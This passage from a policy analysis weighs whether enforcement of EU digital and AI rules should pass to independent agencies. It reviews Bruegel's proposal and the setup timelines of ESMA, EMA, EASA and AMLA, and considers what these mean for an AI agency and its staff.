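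The plan has one unusually useful idea, a legal deadline for each stage of a case, modelled on the 12 to 15 months that the EU now allows for cross-border data protection cases. If the agency missed a deadline and then failed to catch up, the case would go to a board of appeal that could set a final date. This would limit the quiet delays that Zenner and Koomen complain about. The deadlines should be shorter for frontier models, since a provider can release two or three new models in 15 months.

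### Why Bruegel would start with online platforms

Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act first. It gives these reasons:

- Political pressure is strongest there because the law affects what people can say online. In 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives published a report that called the law a foreign censorship threat, and in January 2026 Poland's president vetoed the national law that would have implemented it.
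- The platforms' duties are unlikely to change soon, so the officials who write the law would lose less by parting with its enforcers.
- The Commission keeps narrowing the discretion involved, for example through guidelines on elections and the protection of minors and through rules for auditors.

Bruegel thinks an agency enforcing the Digital Markets Act would reduce political interference but break up useful cooperation with the Commission's competition officials. It objects to an AI agency because the rules and the technology are still changing too fast.

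The difference between platforms and AI is real but could shrink. Bruegel published its paper in March 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules on models and before the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the US government reacts to a penalty against either company as it did to the Google fine, the pressure over AI could match that over platforms. That would strengthen the case for independence but would not make the rules more settled.

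An agency for platforms could also draw experts away from AI work. Bruegel estimates that the agency would need 200 to 250 staff for 21 platforms and search engines, and suggests building it partly from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. The AI Office can also use the centre's researchers, so it would have fewer experts to call on unless the Commission shared or replaced them.

### How long a new agency takes

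The next table shows how many years four EU agencies took to pass each stage. "Opening" is when an agency started its main work. Mature staffing has no agreed definition, so the last column uses about 200 people, close to the size Bruegel suggests for its proposed platform agency. AMLA's last two entries are expected figures.

| Agency | Proposal to law | Law to opening | Opening to first binding decision or opinion | Opening to mature staffing |
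|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMA | 1.2 | 0.1 | Under 3 for a registration; about 4.5 for a fine | 5 to 6 |
| EMA | 2.7 | 1.5 | Under 1 (opinion) | About 5 |
| EASA | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | About 3 |
| AMLA | 2.9 | 1.1 | About 2.5 | About 3, with more than 400 staff |

The Commission proposed EMA in November 1990, EASA in September 2000, ESMA in September 2009 and AMLA in July 2021. EASA took about six years from proposal to maturity, ESMA seven and EMA nine, and AMLA should take seven. All three older agencies kept growing past 200 people, and EMA now has about 900, so a stricter definition of maturity would make these periods much longer.

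Lawmakers adopted ESMA's founding law only 14 months after it was proposed, because the 2008 financial crash had discredited the old arrangements. ESMA then opened within weeks because it took over the staff and offices of a committee of national regulators. It took longer to act against companies, since that committee had never supervised any.

EMA and EASA began work quickly because they inherited experts from earlier European networks. Fees later paid for much of their growth but helped less at the start, because an agency needs money before it has any services to charge for.

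AMLA had no similar network of EU supervisors to absorb. Money-laundering scandals at European banks created the political will for it, but its founding law still took almost three years to pass, and nine cities competed to host it. A task force inside the Commission prepared its offices and recruitment. AMLA is due to begin direct supervision in 2028 and will have just over 400 staff, half of them supervising companies. National officials will join its supervisory teams, so it won't have to find all the expertise itself.

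Moving whole teams can also save time. The European Chemicals Agency started with experts from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, who moved to Finland. This is the best precedent for turning the AI Office into an agency, although some evaluators would probably resign rather than move abroad.

These timetables make the HaDEA plan look less attractive. Using an existing organisation mainly shortens the time between the law passing and the body opening, which was at most a year and a half in all four cases. Passing the law and building up expert staff took much longer, and HaDEA would do little to speed up either.

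### Why these agencies are a biased sample

The table includes only agencies that were created, so it is a poor guide to what happens to a typical proposal. In 2007 the Commission proposed a European telecoms authority, and lawmakers replaced it with a much weaker body of national regulators. The EU still has no general digital regulator 32 years after the expert group recommended one. Scholars were discussing an independent European cartel office in 1995, and the Commission still decides cartel cases itself.

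The agencies that succeeded also tended to have advantages that AI regulation lacks. EMA and EASA took over work that national experts had done together for decades. If proposals without such networks usually fail, the agencies that exist will make founding one look quicker and easier than it is.

Political support for a digital agency is mixed. Ministers from 13 countries were due to discuss a single EU digital regulator in October 2025, according to Bruegel. But Bertuzzi reports that earlier plans met strong opposition because the Commission and national governments did not want to give up powers or pay for another EU body. The range in the table therefore assumes that a proposal succeeds and does not estimate how likely that is.

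### The reviews, the budget and the next models

Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission has until August 2028 to review whether the AI Office's powers and resources are sufficient. By August 2029, the Commission must also assess how enforcement is working and whether a separate EU agency is needed to fix any shortcomings.

The Commission will therefore judge its own enforcement and advise on whether to give it up. De Streel and Meyers want the European Court of Auditors to evaluate EU laws regularly. The AI Office would be a good place to start, especially as the auditors' 2015 criticism of ESMA's record-keeping was specific and useful.

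Zenner and Koomen would set up their agency as part of the EU's 2028–2034 budget instead of waiting for the reviews. Koomen told Bertuzzi that the next opportunity would come only in seven years. Agreeing the funding at the start of a budget period would help, but the Commission published its budget proposal in July 2025, so supporters would have to add the agency to negotiations that are already well advanced. If they missed this budget, they would not have to wait seven years, because lawmakers created EASA, ESMA and AMLA in the middle of budget periods.

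If the Commission proposed an AI agency in mid-2027 and the agency took as long as the four in the table, it would issue its first binding decision or first opinion between late 2030 and the end of 2033. If the Commission waited for the 2029 review and proposed the agency at the start of 2030, that first decision or opinion would come between early 2033 and mid-2036.

Frontier models change much faster than that. A company that releases a new model every six months would release six to 13 of them between the proposal and the agency's first decision. ChatGPT is four years old. Seven years ago, OpenAI had just released the full version of GPT-2, whose stories often stopped making sense within a few paragraphs. Lawmakers designing an agency then would not have known what kind of models it would have to test.

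This doesn't rule out an agency, because the Commission would keep enforcing the Act in the meantime. But it means a founding law should say little about particular tests and make them easy to update. The AI Office must also keep good staff during a long transition, when many won't know where they will be working.

The six-year limit on contract agents could make this harder, because an evaluator who joins the AI Office on such a contract in 2027 must leave by 2033. An agency proposed in mid-2027 would open by late 2031 even at EMA's pace, in time to hire her, but one proposed in 2030 might not open until 2034, after she had to leave.
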